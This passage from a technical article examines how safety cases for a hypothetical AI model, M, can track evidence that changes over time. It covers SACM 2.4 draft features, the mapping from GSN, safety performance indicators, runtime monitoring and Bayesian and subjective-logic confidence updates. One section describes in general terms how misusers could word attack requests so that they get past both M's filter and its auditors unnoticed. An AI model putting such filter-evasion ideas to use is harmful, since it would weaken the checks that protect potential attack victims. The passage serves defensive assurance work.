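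The remaining dates also lost their type. Martin (2016), in *Model uses undefined 'date' type*, pointed out that the draft of 2.0 used a type called "date" without defining it. The task force responded by making the fields plain text. This makes "2026-03-01", "1 March 2026" and "01/03/26" all acceptable, although an American reader would take the last one to mean 3 January. Software can't reliably sort such dates. The text of 2.3 gives the type as "date" again, and in January 2026 Martin, who works for the research organisation MITRE, reported again that it was undefined.

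The missing end date matters more than the missing type. A company can easily adopt a single date format, but it would still have no standard place to put an expiry date. Revocations are also a little harder to record. OMG mentions revocation in 2.3 as an example of an event, but an event has no separate field for its kind, so the word "revocation" would have to go in the event's name or description.

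### What every 2.4 tool would have to support

OMG published the 2.4 beta in September 2026 for information only, and still directs anyone who wants to comply with the standard to version 2.3. The task force circulated drafts of the new chapters in spring 2026, but details may have changed before September, since OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel 2.4 RTF Agenda* (2026) set aside a morning in June to review the issues and resolutions from five ballots. The agenda lists the goals of 2.4 as a simpler model, a more powerful profile for general modelling tools, and preparation for a move to a new base language. Changing evidence isn't among them, although several of the additions would help with it.

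The drafts separate a mandatory core from a non-binding ("informative") chapter of "advanced capabilities". Tool makers can claim support for each advanced capability individually.

| Addition in the drafts | Status |
|---|---|
| A separate field for defeat | Core |
| Constraints that can apply to any element | Core |
| References to a part of an outside document | Core |
| Strengths, truth values, inference types and rules | Optional: Advanced Argument |
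| The reason for a defeat, reviewers' assessments and change statuses | Optional: Assessment |
| Dates and durations of validity | Optional: DateTimeDuration |
| Typed numbers, such as percentages | Optional: NamedValue Types |

Any element of the argument, including an evidence reference or a link, can be marked as defeated in the new "isDefeated" field. This field is separate from the one that records whether an author has asserted or assumed a claim, so a defeated assumption still appears as an assumption. If the field is empty, nobody has yet determined whether the element is defeated. This is an improvement on GSN, which has no mark for a claim in doubt.

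But the default value is "false", so a new claim counts as undefeated before anyone has examined it. To show that the answer is unknown, an author has to remove the value. The opposite default would probably suit a safety case better.

The draft also gives links a clearer meaning. If a supporting claim is undefeated, so is the claim above it, but if a counter-claim is undefeated, its target is defeated. OMG defines evidence and counter-evidence in the same way. These definitions conflict for M's filter if the developer enters the twenty good audits as evidence for the claim and the bad one as counter-evidence. One makes the claim undefeated, the other makes it defeated, and the draft core has no rule for choosing between them.

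OMG's 2.4 draft also makes constraints more useful. In 2.3, an ImplementationConstraint belongs to one element and is used mainly in templates. In the draft, constraints are separate objects that can refer to anything in the model, or to a larger system model that contains the safety case. M's developer could write one constraint that limits the filter's miss rate and connect it to both the claim and the filter's design.

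The Artifact class gains an address for an outside document and a reference to a particular part of it. For M, these could identify the weekly entries in the audit log. The old "date" field becomes a version's release date, written in the international format (2026-03-01 for 1 March 2026). Software can sort these dates even though the field still contains text.

### Rules and strengths

The Advanced Argument option lets an author specify how a claim depends on its supports. The default inference type, "collective", means that every source is necessary and that together they are sufficient. Other types mark a source as necessary, sufficient, or both, or as only making the target more probable.

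A 2.4 file can therefore show that M's top claim needs all of its supports, which a finished GSN diagram cannot.

OMG illustrates inference types with a murder inquiry. The killer wore a yellow coat and Bill has one, so the probability that Bill is the killer rises to 0.6. A second inference runs from the claim about the killer's coat to the inference about Bill. If the killer turns out not to have worn a yellow coat, the second inference defeats the first. Bill still has a yellow coat, but that no longer supports the claim that he is the killer. Similarly, once customers can fine-tune M, the report of its March test remains accurate but no longer supports the claim about M today.

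The option also has a field for whether a claim is true. A developer could record that "Customers cannot fine-tune M" is defeated and false, and that the ability claim has lost its support but may or may not be false. An author can leave the truth field empty, or replace it with a value from another logic, such as one with a third value between true and false.

Strengths are named values that an author attaches to a claim or link, and constraints can calculate one strength from others. The task force added typed numbers because SACM had no equivalent to the concept of strength in Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0. The draft has fields for the numbers but doesn't recommend a formula for combining them, so each author has to choose and defend one.

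An author who needs some other kind of inference can write a rule. Rules are ordered, and earlier ones take precedence. But the content of a rule is just text, with an optional link to the terminology part. One developer might write a rule in a programming language and another in English, and a tool could import both without being able to evaluate either.

### Validity periods

In version 1.0, validity dates applied to evidence and to evaluators' ratings. The DateTimeDuration option in the 2.4 draft restores these dates and lets an author attach them to any element, which OMG says is needed to support ISO 15026, an international standard on assurance. For M, the 180-day limit belongs on the link from the March result to the claim about the present, as in the GSN version.

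A period can have fixed dates, repeat at intervals or run from the start or end of another period. M's developer could make the March result valid for 180 days from the end of the test, and would then not have to recalculate the expiry date after a retest. The developer could also make each filter audit valid for ten days, so that a broken audit process would show up as expired evidence instead of a long run of old good results.

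A period can also depend on a condition, which the draft calls a "mode". A mode might be a phase of development or the result of a constraint. For example, the developer could define a mode that lasts as long as fine-tuning is open, and make the link from the March result invalid during that mode. An invalid period overrides a valid one only if it comes earlier in the list. If the author listed the valid period first, the March result would still count as valid after fine-tuning opened, at least until August.

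If an element has no validity period, OMG assumes that people understand the period in some other way or that the element is always valid. This is convenient for definitions and most claims about the past, but risky for test results, because the evidence never expires if an author forgets the date.

### Recording reviews and repairs

In the 2.4 draft, an assessment is a layer of judgements on top of a safety case. OMG added it because experts may disagree about the same case, and because authors may want to keep a record of ideas they tried and rejected.

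An assessor can record a gap, which is a statement that something is missing. The assessor can also provide an element that replaces an existing one, or use a special element called Null to remove it. Each replacement can have a type of change (unchanged, addition, deletion or modification) and one of five statuses, which OMG adapted from Carmen Cârlan's 2024 work on checkable safety arguments:

- **consistent:** it fits what the safety case needs
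- **recheck:** it fits for now, but somebody should look at it again later
- **needsRevision:** it needs a change that nobody has made yet
- **changed:** somebody has changed it to repair the case
- **obsolete:** the repair no longer needs it

On 29 August, M's reviewer could open an assessment, record the gap "No current test of M's ability", and enter an unchanged copy of the ability claim with the status "needsRevision". After a retest in September, a second assessment could replace the March report with the new one and mark the ability claim "recheck" until somebody confirmed that both tests used the same tasks.

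The original safety case would still be available. This gives the response team in the fifth question what it needs, because it could start with the argument from release day and apply the assessments one at a time. Under the draft's ordering rules, later assessments override earlier ones, and a judgement made directly in an assessment overrides any in the assessments it contains.

The same order could cause trouble when two assessors disagree. Suppose a regulator applies the 1% limit to each week's audit and the developer applies it to the cumulative rate. If somebody combines their assessments, the one later in the list takes precedence, even if nobody chose that order deliberately. The only field specific to an assessment is an optional identifier, which OMG suggests using to look up details such as the assessor's name in a separate database. The team also needs to know when each judgement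 took effect, but the file includes that only if somebody adds dates with the DateTimeDuration option.

The Assessment option also has a field that records whether somebody decided on a defeat by opinion, by the logic of the inferences, or by a rule. The default is opinion. If the field is set to "by rule", the file must refer to at least one rule. A reader can then tell whether a person rejected the claim about M's filter or a program found that the miss rate was above 1%, and the two cases call for different follow-up questions.

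### Translating GSN into SACM

Version 2.3 leaves the translation to an outside web page. The 2.4 draft includes a detailed mapping in an informative annex, where OMG states that SACM can capture every GSN concept. OMG recommends writing cases directly in SACM but also allows GSN as a notation on top of it.

| GSN | SACM 2.4 draft |
|---|---|
| Goal | Its own class, which plays the part of a claim |
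| Strategy | Its own class, which can sit between goals in a chain of inferences |
| Solution | Artifact |
| Context | Artifact |
| Assumption | Claim, declared "assumed" |
| Justification | Claim, declared "axiomatic" |
| SupportedBy, to a goal or strategy | AssertedInference |
| SupportedBy, to a solution | AssertedEvidence |
| InContextOf, to a context | AssertedContext |
| InContextOf, to an assumption or justification | AssertedInference |
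| Challenge | A link marked as a counter-argument |
| Away element | An element that cites another |
| Modules and contracts | Packages, interface packages and binding packages |

The arrows also change direction, because a SACM link has the support as its source and the claim as its target.

Translating M's argument from GSN into SACM preserves its structure but doesn't add the information that GSN lacked. The context box that says "The test result has a life of 180 days, to 28 August 2026" becomes an artifact containing the same sentence. A person still has to read it and fill in the validity period.

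The mapping can also change what an assumption covers. A GSN assumption covers everything beneath it. In the SACM draft, it becomes a claim that supports the goal or strategy it is attached to, and inferences run only upward. If M's author had attached the assumption "Customers cannot fine-tune M" to the top claim, defeating it would affect that claim but not the ability claim lower down.

Version 2.3 lets authors attach a claim directly as a precondition, but the draft core does not. Authors would presumably use a "necessary" inference instead, which serves much the same purpose but belongs to the optional Advanced Argument part.

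### Model M in version 2.4

The listing below is shorthand for the draft's classes and fields. A real file would use XMI, a standard XML format for exchanging models, and would be far longer. The claim names match those in the GSN version.

```
SUPPORT A
Artifact ReportA           "Attack-task test report"
  versionReleaseDate = 2026-03-01
DateTimeDuration TestDay   2026-03-01 to 2026-03-01
DateTimeDuration LifeA     from 0 to 180 days after TestDay ends
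Rule RA                    "Defeated outside LifeA"
Claim GA1                  "M solved at most 10% on 1 March 2026"
Claim GA                   "M solves at most 10% of the tasks"
AssertedEvidence           ReportA -> GA1
AssertedInference IA       GA1 -> GA
  validityDuration = LifeA
  defeationMechanism = byRule
  defeationRule = RA

SUPPORT B
Artifact LogB              "Weekly filter audit log"
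  externalDocumentIRI = (address of the log)
Rule RB                    "Defeated if latest weekly miss rate > 1%"
Claim GB                   "The filter misses at most 1%"
  defeationMechanism = byRule
  defeationRule = RB
AssertedEvidence           LogB -> GB

SUPPORT C
Artifact OfferC            "How the developer offers M"
Claim GC1                  "M's weights are not public"
Claim GC2                  "Customers cannot fine-tune M"
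AssertedEvidence           OfferC -> GC1
AssertedEvidence           OfferC -> GC2
AssertedInference          GC1 -> IA    inferenceType = necessary
AssertedInference          GC2 -> IA    inferenceType = necessary

TOP CLAIM
Claim G0                   "M's cyber-misuse risk is acceptably low"
AssertedInference          GA -> G0     inferenceType = collective
AssertedInference          GB -> G0     inferenceType = collective
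AssertedInference          GC1 -> G0    inferenceType = collective
AssertedInference          GC2 -> G0    inferenceType = collective
```

The original wording of Claim B did not specify whether the limit applied to the weekly or the cumulative rate, so the developer had to choose. Rule RB applies the limit to each week, which means the audit with 18 misses defeats GB. If the rule had used the cumulative rate of 0.47%, GB would have remained undefeated. Vague wording can go unnoticed in a GSN box for years, but a programmer who has to implement the rule will probably ask which rate to use.

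| Event | Work outside the file | Change in the file | Effect on G0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit finds 18 misses | A program reads the log and applies RB | GB becomes defeated | Defeated |
| 29 August arrives | A program compares the date with LifeA and applies RA | IA becomes defeated | The draft has no rule |
| Fine-tuning opens | A person or program notices the change in the service | GC2 becomes defeated and false, and IA becomes defeated | Defeated |

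"Defeated" for G0 means only that the argument for it has failed, so the developer can leave G0's truth field empty.

The second row shows two gaps in the draft. First, the draft doesn't connect the end of a validity period to defeat, which is why the listing needs RA. Second, no definition makes GA defeated when the link IA fails. GA's only source is then GA1, a claim about March that nobody disputes, and GA's default value is undefeated. A program that followed the draft literally could therefore leave the ability claim marked as undefeated with nothing to support it.

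A sensible tool would instead empty the "isDefeated" field on GA and then on G0 to show that the status of both is unsettled. The top claim would then be undetermined after expiry but defeated after fine-tuning, which is the distinction the fourth question is about. The developer would have to supply the rule for emptying the field, and another tool might use a different rule.

### What other software has to do

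In both SACM 2.3 and the 2.4 drafts, OMG requires most conforming tools to import and export files that follow the relevant part of the model. A tool could claim support for every option without evaluating a rule. Martin (2026) proposed the new conformance text in *update conformance* because the old text did not fully reflect the 2.4 metamodel, and his proposal keeps the file-based approach.

M's developer would therefore need at least three pieces of software. One has to fetch the audit log, find the latest week and divide the misses by the requests. Another has to interpret RA and RB, which the developer must first write in a language the program can parse. The third has to compare LifeA with the date every day, because the file won't change by itself on 29 August. None of this is difficult for three supports, but each piece can fail, and the draft has no standard way to record that the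 monitor has stopped working.

University of York's *Isabelle/SACM* adds checking to the format by implementing SACM inside Isabelle, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Authors can link claims to the results of formal verification, which suits claims that follow from a design. But the miss rate of M's filter depends on what people send to it, so a proof could not replace the weekly audit. Other researchers have built tools that execute SACM models while a system is running.

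M's file depends on three optional parts of 2.4: Advanced Argument for its rules and inference types, Assessment for the link between rules and defeat, and DateTimeDuration for how long the test result stays valid. A regulator's tool could meet the mandatory requirements without supporting any of these parts. The regulator might then see only M's claims, links and current defeat marks, with no sign that the March result has an end date. Before sending the file, M's developer should ask which optional parts the regulator's tool supports and, if the answer is unclear, repeat the end date in the text of the claim.

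## How can a claim be tied to live monitoring data?

SACM 2.4 can store a rule about the audit of M's filter, but another program has to read the audit and apply the rule. Before that, someone has to decide what to measure, what value should raise an alarm, and which claim the alarm counts against. Engineers working on aircraft, driverless cars and underwater robots have proposed methods for all of these steps. The hardest part is interpreting a lack of alarms, because the system may be working well or the monitor may be missing its failures.

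### Dynamic safety cases

The idea of a dynamic safety case comes from Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), who proposed it in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, a four-page paper with an example from aviation. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a set of slides based on the paper, Habli lists four principles:

- **Continuity:** safety is a property of a system in operation, so the reasoning about it has to continue after approval.
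- **Proactivity:** engineers should look for early signs of hazardous behaviour as well as faults and failures.
- **Computability:** it should be possible to calculate current confidence from operating data, which may require a lot of automation.
- **Updatability:** the argument is well formed but never quite finished, and it lists the tasks that remain open.

The lifecycle has four activities, which repeat for as long as the system operates.

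| Activity | What engineers do | Example from M |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Find the sources of doubt in the argument and match each to something measurable | The filter may get worse, so count its misses |
| Monitor | Collect the data | Run the weekly audit |
| Analyse | Compare the data with thresholds and update confidence in the connected claims | Compare the miss rate with 1% |
| Respond | Change the system, its surroundings or the safety case | Repair the filter, or narrow the top claim |

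A dynamic safety case also contains update rules, which specify in advance what should happen when the data change. Habli gives two examples. In one, part of an argument assumes that traffic density stays below a certain level. If density exceeds that level, the rule removes everything in the argument that depends on the assumption. In the other, the rule creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence if confidence in a branch of the argument drops below a threshold.

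The second kind of rule would suit M better, because deleting the argument about the filter after a bad audit would leave reviewers with less information just when they needed it. Marking the defeated claim with a cross, as in GSN, would record the problem without removing anything.

A developer can write rules only for changes it has thought of. Habli replies that accidents are rarely total surprises. The information was usually available, but it was hard to find, complicated to analyse or given low priority. This defence is reasonable in aviation, where pilots and airlines routinely report incidents, but it is weaker for an AI model because people who misuse it try not to be noticed.

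### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, made live measurements a formal part of the safety case. It requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) so that developers keep checking whether a safety case is valid and act when it isn't (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). SPIs are "metrics supported by evidence that use threshold comparisons" and relate to claims in the safety case (definition quoted in Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*).

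A safety performance indicator (SPI) works as a true-or-false statement, such as "the filter missed at most 1% of prohibited requests this week". Each SPI is tied to a particular claim, and a false SPI indicates that the claim has been violated.

M's developer probably also tracks ordinary performance figures, such as how quickly M answers and how often the filter blocks harmless requests. Customers care about both, but neither is an SPI because neither counts against a claim in M's safety case. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, sees tying SPIs to claims as an advantage over the usual data dashboard, which may display dozens of figures without showing why they matter. If an SPI worsens, an engineer can follow the argument upward to see what it affects.

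UL 4600 also distinguishes leading from lagging indicators. A lagging indicator, such as the number of accidents, changes only after something has gone wrong, while a leading indicator gives earlier warning. Diemert's example of a leading indicator is the number of near misses. Herd and colleagues suggest counting how often a vehicle's perception software identifies objects with low confidence.

M's developer has to depend mostly on leading indicators, such as the filter's miss rate. The obvious lagging indicator, the number of cyberattacks that people carried out with M's help, is a poor one because attackers rarely announce which model they used. The count could stay at zero for years even if people were using M in attacks.

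Diemert describes four parts of an indicator, which he takes from earlier work by Denney and Pai. In M's case they are:

- **Measures:** the raw counts, such as 18 misses and 1,000 requests
- **Metric:** the figure calculated from them, here a miss rate of 1.8%
- **Threshold:** the limit of 1%
- **Exposure:** the period over which the threshold applies

Claim B's original wording left out exposure. Diemert prefers a function that sorts the metric's values into categories such as "OK", "Warning" and "Danger", so a developer can respond to a slightly worrying value without treating the claim as false.

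According to Diemert, no notation for attaching an indicator to an argument is in wide use. One option is to add machine-readable labels to the text of a GSN goal, as Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) do in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. One label identifies the monitor and another contains the condition it checks. If the condition fails, the goal gets the label "Reopened" and a log of what happened. Their example is a nuclear inspection robot. They have built only the design-time part, which regenerates the argument when the results of certain formal checks change, and the runtime monitors are still planned.

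### Finding out what to monitor

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, address an earlier question, which is how to choose the indicators. They find that existing approaches often use whatever data happen to be available or rely on engineers' judgement. Their own method derives the monitors from the argument:

1. Before deployment, engineers go through the safety case element by element. For each one, they ask whether any foreseeable event during operation could defeat it, and they write the answer down as a challenge.
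2. They name the counter-evidence that would make each challenge true.
3. They specify how to detect that counter-evidence: what to monitor, which criterion to apply and what value should act as the trigger.
4. After deployment, when a trigger fires, they assess which parts of the safety case it affects. They then either rebut the challenge or act on it.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call the result an operational dialectic argument. It uses GSN's symbols for challenges, but every challenge is hypothetical until its counter-evidence appears. GSN has no symbol for a hypothetical challenge, so a team using the method should probably keep these challenges in a separate diagram.

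The example is a driverless car, and in particular the component that detects objects.

| Possible challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The component performs worse than its safety requirement allows | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | 10% above the rate in testing |
| The car operates in conditions that the developers did not predict | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test data |
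| Somebody has changed the vehicle since testing | Reports of new sensors or processors | Any such report |
| Somebody has changed the detection software | The version running on the car | A version that nobody has approved |

As the table shows, a monitor can be an office procedure as well as a sensor. Another trigger fires when more than six months have passed since the last camera calibration, so the method covers expiry too.

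The 10% margin for missed pedestrians is meant as an early warning. The component did comfortably better in testing than required, so a miss rate 10% higher than in testing still meets the requirement. But it suggests that something in the safety case is wrong. The tests may have been unrepresentative, the cars may be driving somewhere unexpected, or the engineers may have set the trigger badly. The problem could affect the whole fleet or only the cars in one region.

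A rebuttal might be that other sensors make up for the shortfall, or that the misses happened in very unusual conditions. If the engineers find no rebuttal, they can lower the cars' speed, keep them out of certain places or take the fleet off the road. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want any such restriction to appear at the top of the safety case while it applies.

The car is only an illustration, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy leave case studies by independent engineers to later work. The method's main advantage is that it gives a reason for every monitor. It can't produce a monitor for an event nobody foresaw, but the regular reviews they also recommend give engineers a chance to add one.

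### Support B, step by step

Here are the main challenges to support B that the method might produce, using the element names from the GSN version of M's argument.

| Element | Challenge | Data | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB | The filter misses more than 1% of prohibited requests | Misses in the weekly audit | More than 10 misses in 1,000 requests |
| As2 | The audited requests no longer resemble what misusers send | Tricks reported by the red team, researchers or the public | A working trick that is absent from the audit |
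| Con3 | The definition of prohibited requests has changed | The version of the developer's usage policy | Any change to the definition |
| SnB | The audit has stopped or shrunk | Its date and number of requests | No audit for ten days, or fewer than 1,000 requests |

The car example's 10% margin would set the first trigger too low here. The audits have shown 4 misses per 1,000 requests, so the trigger would be 4.4 and any week with 5 misses would set it off. Even if the filter's true miss rate stayed at 0.4%, about 37% of weekly random samples would contain 5 or more misses. People would soon learn to ignore the alarm, as the train drivers did with their buzzer.

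With a trigger of 11 misses, the first count above 1%, chance would cause a false alarm only about once in seven years. But if the true rate rose to 1.2%, roughly a third of the audits would still fall below the trigger. As a compromise, the developer could use Diemert's categories and set "Warning" at 9 misses, which chance would produce about once a year, and "Danger" at 11.

The audit with 18 misses is well into "Danger", and the developer has to assess it. A labelling error might be a plausible rebuttal. If 9 of the 18 turned out to be harmless requests that reviewers had labelled as prohibited, the miss rate would fall to about 0.9%. Bad luck is not a plausible rebuttal, because a filter with a true miss rate of 0.4% would produce 18 or more misses less than once in a million audits. The cumulative rate of 0.47% is not one either, because the exposure is now one week.

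Suppose the labels are correct and most of the 18 requests use the same new trick. The developer could repair the filter, audit a fresh sample immediately, and in the meantime let only customers whose identity it has checked ask about cybersecurity. It would also follow Hawkins and Ryan Conmy by rewriting the top claim for this period as "M's cyber-misuse risk is acceptably low while only verified customers can ask about cybersecurity". That claim would need its own argument, since some attackers may be able to pass an identity check.

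### When the monitor misses failures

Suppose instead that the twenty-first audit had shown 4 misses, like all the others, but misusers had found a way to word attack requests that looked harmless to both the filter and the reviewers. The reviewers would not label these requests as prohibited, so the audit would not include them. If these requests made up 2% of all prohibited requests and all got past the filter, the true miss rate would be about 2.4%, while the audit would still show 0.4%.

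Driverless cars have the same problem. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian has no record of the miss, so the count of missed pedestrians has to come from another source, such as a second sensor or people who review the footage. Herd and colleagues demonstrate their method by counting the traffic cones that a detector misses, which they can do because their simulator records the position of every cone.

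A monitor that reports no problem therefore supports a claim only if it would probably have detected a problem had there been one. That is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy agree that the safety case should justify why the monitors are effective, but they leave the structure of that argument to further work. Asking what could defeat each element, as they do, is still a good way to begin, and the challenges to As2 and SnB above came from doing so.

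Ratiu and colleagues observe that UL 4600 and the literature around it contain many examples of SPIs but often don't explain how the SPIs contribute to safety. They propose an argument pattern, which they describe as initial work, to make this reasoning explicit. An author can then see what might undermine confidence in the chosen SPIs and add further indicators to measure whether those SPIs are adequate.

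For M's audit, the reasoning would have to include at least these claims:

- The audit covers the kinds of request that misusers send.
- Reviewers recognise prohibited requests when they see them.
- A rise in the miss rate shows up before serious harm occurs.
- Somebody receives the alarm and can act on it in time.

Further indicators could test some of them. The red team could plant disguised attack requests among those that reviewers read, and the developer could track how many the reviewers label correctly. The developer could also count filter failures found outside the audit, for example on social media. One such failure might be an isolated case, but several of the same kind would suggest a gap in the audit.

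A third indicator could track how much the weekly counts vary. The invented example has exactly 4 misses in each of twenty audits to keep the arithmetic simple, but real counts from fresh random samples would typically vary by about 2 in either direction. Identical counts in practice would be alarming, because they would suggest that somebody was running the same 1,000 requests through the same filter every week.

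These indicators need justifying too, and in principle the process could continue forever. A sensible place to stop is a check whose correct answer the developer already knows. The developer knows which requests it planted, so it can score them without trusting the reviewers' judgement. But planted requests can only test for tricks that the red team has thought of. If a trick is new to both the red team and the reviewers, the developer will probably hear about it from outsiders, if at all.

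### Evaluating a SACM model while the system runs

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) automate the connection between data and argument in *ACCESS*, a seven-step method for developing a system around its safety case, with a prototype tool called ACME. In the first five steps, engineers build the argument as a SACM model, link it to design documents and test results, and check it. In the optional sixth step, they choose which parts of the argument should depend on runtime data. In the seventh, software evaluates those parts while the system operates.

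The link has four components:

1. A small data model has a field for each value that the engineers want to monitor.
2. A program called a runtime data driver copies live values into those fields.
3. An Artifact in the SACM file points to the data model and contains a rule that returns true or false. An ImplementationConstraint holds the rule.
4. Another program runs the rules at regular intervals. If a rule returns false, the part of the argument that relies on it becomes invalid.

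The case study is an underwater vehicle that does maintenance in an enclosed pond. One of its controllers has to slow the vehicle to 0.1 metres per second near a fixed obstacle, so the argument for this controller depends on the vehicle's sensors. A conventional safety case would rely on an analysis of how often the sensor hardware fails. Wei and colleagues added a claim that the obstacle readings stay within specified ranges, such as −50 to 50 for horizontal distance and −10 to 0 for depth. Their software checked the readings every 50 milliseconds. The readings were simulated because the vehicle was not ready for operational trials.

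The evaluation software only reports whether the argument still holds. The vehicle's own software can use that report to move to a safe state, for example by stopping. This separation prevents a badly written rule from steering the vehicle directly, but it also means that a report of an invalid argument has no effect unless somebody has designed a response to it. In AC-ROS, a robot framework that Diemert describes, a failed check in the safety argument instead triggers the robot to reconfigure itself. Separation seems wiser for M, because a labelling error could set off the audit's alarm, and a person should probably look at the 18 requests before cutting off customers.

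Wei and colleagues measured the effort involved by asking three engineers to develop the same two subsystems. One worked by hand, one used general modelling tools and one used ACME. For a power supply unit, the first five steps took 505 minutes by hand, 185 with general tools and 83 with ACME. The last two steps took 77 minutes with general tools and 4 with ACME. They were impossible by hand because software cannot evaluate a paper argument. Since only one engineer used each method, some of the difference may be due to the engineers themselves.

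Evaluation could be too slow for some systems. ACME took 4.1 seconds to evaluate the largest set of models from the two real projects (5,689 elements). A set of 109 elements took 0.1 seconds, twice the interval between checks on the underwater vehicle, so checks that frequent are presumably practical only for a small part of an argument. A few seconds would make no difference to M's filter audit, which is weekly.

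The range check detects only some sensor failures. It would reject a distance of 900, but a sensor that failed to detect a wall could still produce readings within the permitted ranges. A sensor that never sent any data would also pass, because the data model starts with a zero in all six fields that the rule checks, zero is within every permitted range, and the rule ignores the time stamp. In their car example, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy cover missing data with a trigger that fires if the lidar, a laser-based sensor, provides no output to the detection component.

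A rule for M's audit could include a similar check:

```
return audit.ageInDays <= 10
   and audit.requests >= 1000
   and audit.misses / audit.requests <= 0.01
```

If the reviewers stopped work, this rule would fail after ten days, whereas a rule with only the third condition would keep passing based on the last good audit. But this rule returns "false" both when audits stop and when the filter gets worse, so the developer should split it in two, attaching the first two conditions to the audit log and the third to GB. A missing audit would then leave GB without current support, while 18 misses would be evidence against GB.

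## How should new observations change confidence in a claim?

Under the yes-or-no rule for safety performance indicators, the week with 18 misses defeats the claim about M's filter at once. Anyone can check that result, but the rule treats an audit with 11 misses the same as one with 100, and good results don't raise confidence in the claim. Herd and Heinemann point out that under such a rule, only a periodic review by experts can give a system credit for a long run without violations.

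Confidence can also change by degrees. Bayesian counting converts the numbers of successes and failures into a probability, while a rule based on subjective logic raises confidence slowly and cuts it sharply after a violation. The two methods give different results for M's bad week, mainly because they treat the twenty good weeks before it differently.

### Counting successes and failures

In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) apply Bayesian counting to an aircraft that uses a neural network to steer itself along a runway. They want to prevent the aircraft from running off the side. Their "safety architecture" models the events that could lead to this accident and the barriers that should stop them. One barrier switches off the neural network when the aircraft strays too far.

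1. The barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. Denney and Pai represent this as a beta distribution, Beta(24, 8), which describes what someone might believe about an unknown success rate after 24 successes and 8 failures. Its mean is 24/32, or 0.75.
2. In operation, the barrier fails during 4 of 10 taxi runs. Adding these counts gives Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 0.714.
3. They put the new figure into the safety architecture, along with a higher estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings. The estimated probability of running off the side rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000.
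4. Dividing the new probability by the approved one gives a risk ratio of 1.49.

The indicator for this barrier allows at most 2 failures in 10, so a yes-or-no rule would reject the claim. But the Bayesian estimate of the barrier's reliability drops by less than four percentage points, and the accident stays in the "low" risk category.

The main advantage of this method is that its architecture shows how much a weaker barrier affects the estimated risk. In a further example, the operators also relax the emergency braking. The estimated risk is then about 15 times the approved level and no longer acceptable, although no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin "practical drift".

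However, it is easy to count observations that don't test the claim. The update for the runway markings implies that the markings were hard to see on only four of the ten runs. If so, the barrier failed all four times the aircraft needed it. The update counts the other six runs as successes even though they didn't test the barrier, and leaving them out would lower the mean to 24/36, or 0.67. M's audit doesn't have this problem because it includes only requests that the filter should block.

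Pooling all 21 weeks of M's audit creates a different problem, because it gives a miss rate of only 0.47% even though the audit found 1.8% in the latest week. Bayesian counting from a weak prior (one imaginary miss and one imaginary catch) would put the probability that the miss rate exceeds 1% at practically zero. If the filter kept missing 1.8%, the pooled rate would not exceed the 1% limit until the sixteenth bad week.

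The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the filter has one fixed miss rate. *BAM* (2022), a paper on learning with adaptive memory, shows the same failure in a simulation where the success rate swings between 0.2 and 0.8. Plain Bayesian updating settled on the average and became increasingly certain of it.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic splits an opinion about a claim into belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. With r successes, s failures and a prior weight W, each is a share of the total, N:

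```
N = r + s + W
b = r / N
d = s / N
u = W / N
```

The prior weight W, usually 2, controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence arrives. With no evidence, the uncertainty u is 1. One success and one failure give belief, disbelief and uncertainty of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, while a hundred of each give about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. A single probability would be 0.5 in both cases and would not show the difference in uncertainty.

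Herd and Heinemann use the example of a car's detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Belief is therefore 2,334/2,442, or 0.9558, disbelief is 0.0434 and uncertainty is 0.0008. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because they can't be sure how good the test data are.

This belief is just the detection rate, whereas the claim is that the detector performs well enough. The formula gives 0.9558 whether "well enough" means finding 90% of cones, in which case the test would support the claim almost beyond doubt, or 99%, in which case the test would all but refute it.

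The runtime monitor handles this better because it has a threshold. A camera frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The monitor groups frames into windows of ten and turns each window into an opinion, which consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Nine good frames and one violation give a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and the same uncertainty. But a frame with no cones counts as good, so driving along a road without cones raises confidence in the cone detector. This is the same mistake as counting taxi runs that never needed the barrier.

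After each window, the monitor updates the opinion about the claim, ω, using the window's opinion, ω_SPI:

```
ω' = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)
```

The part in brackets comes first. The symbol ⊕ stands for cumulative fusion, which combines two opinions based on separate evidence. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) gives the formulas:

```
b = (b1·u2 + b2·u1) / (u1 + u2 − u1·u2)
u = u1·u2 / (u1 + u2 − u1·u2)
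```

If both opinions use the same W, this is equivalent to adding their counts, so the method is ordinary Bayesian counting up to this point.

The rest of the equation is the penalty. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so evidence of violations becomes belief in a challenge to the claim. The symbol ⊠ is the "refuting challenger" operation from *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). The operation moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the strength of the challenge, and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

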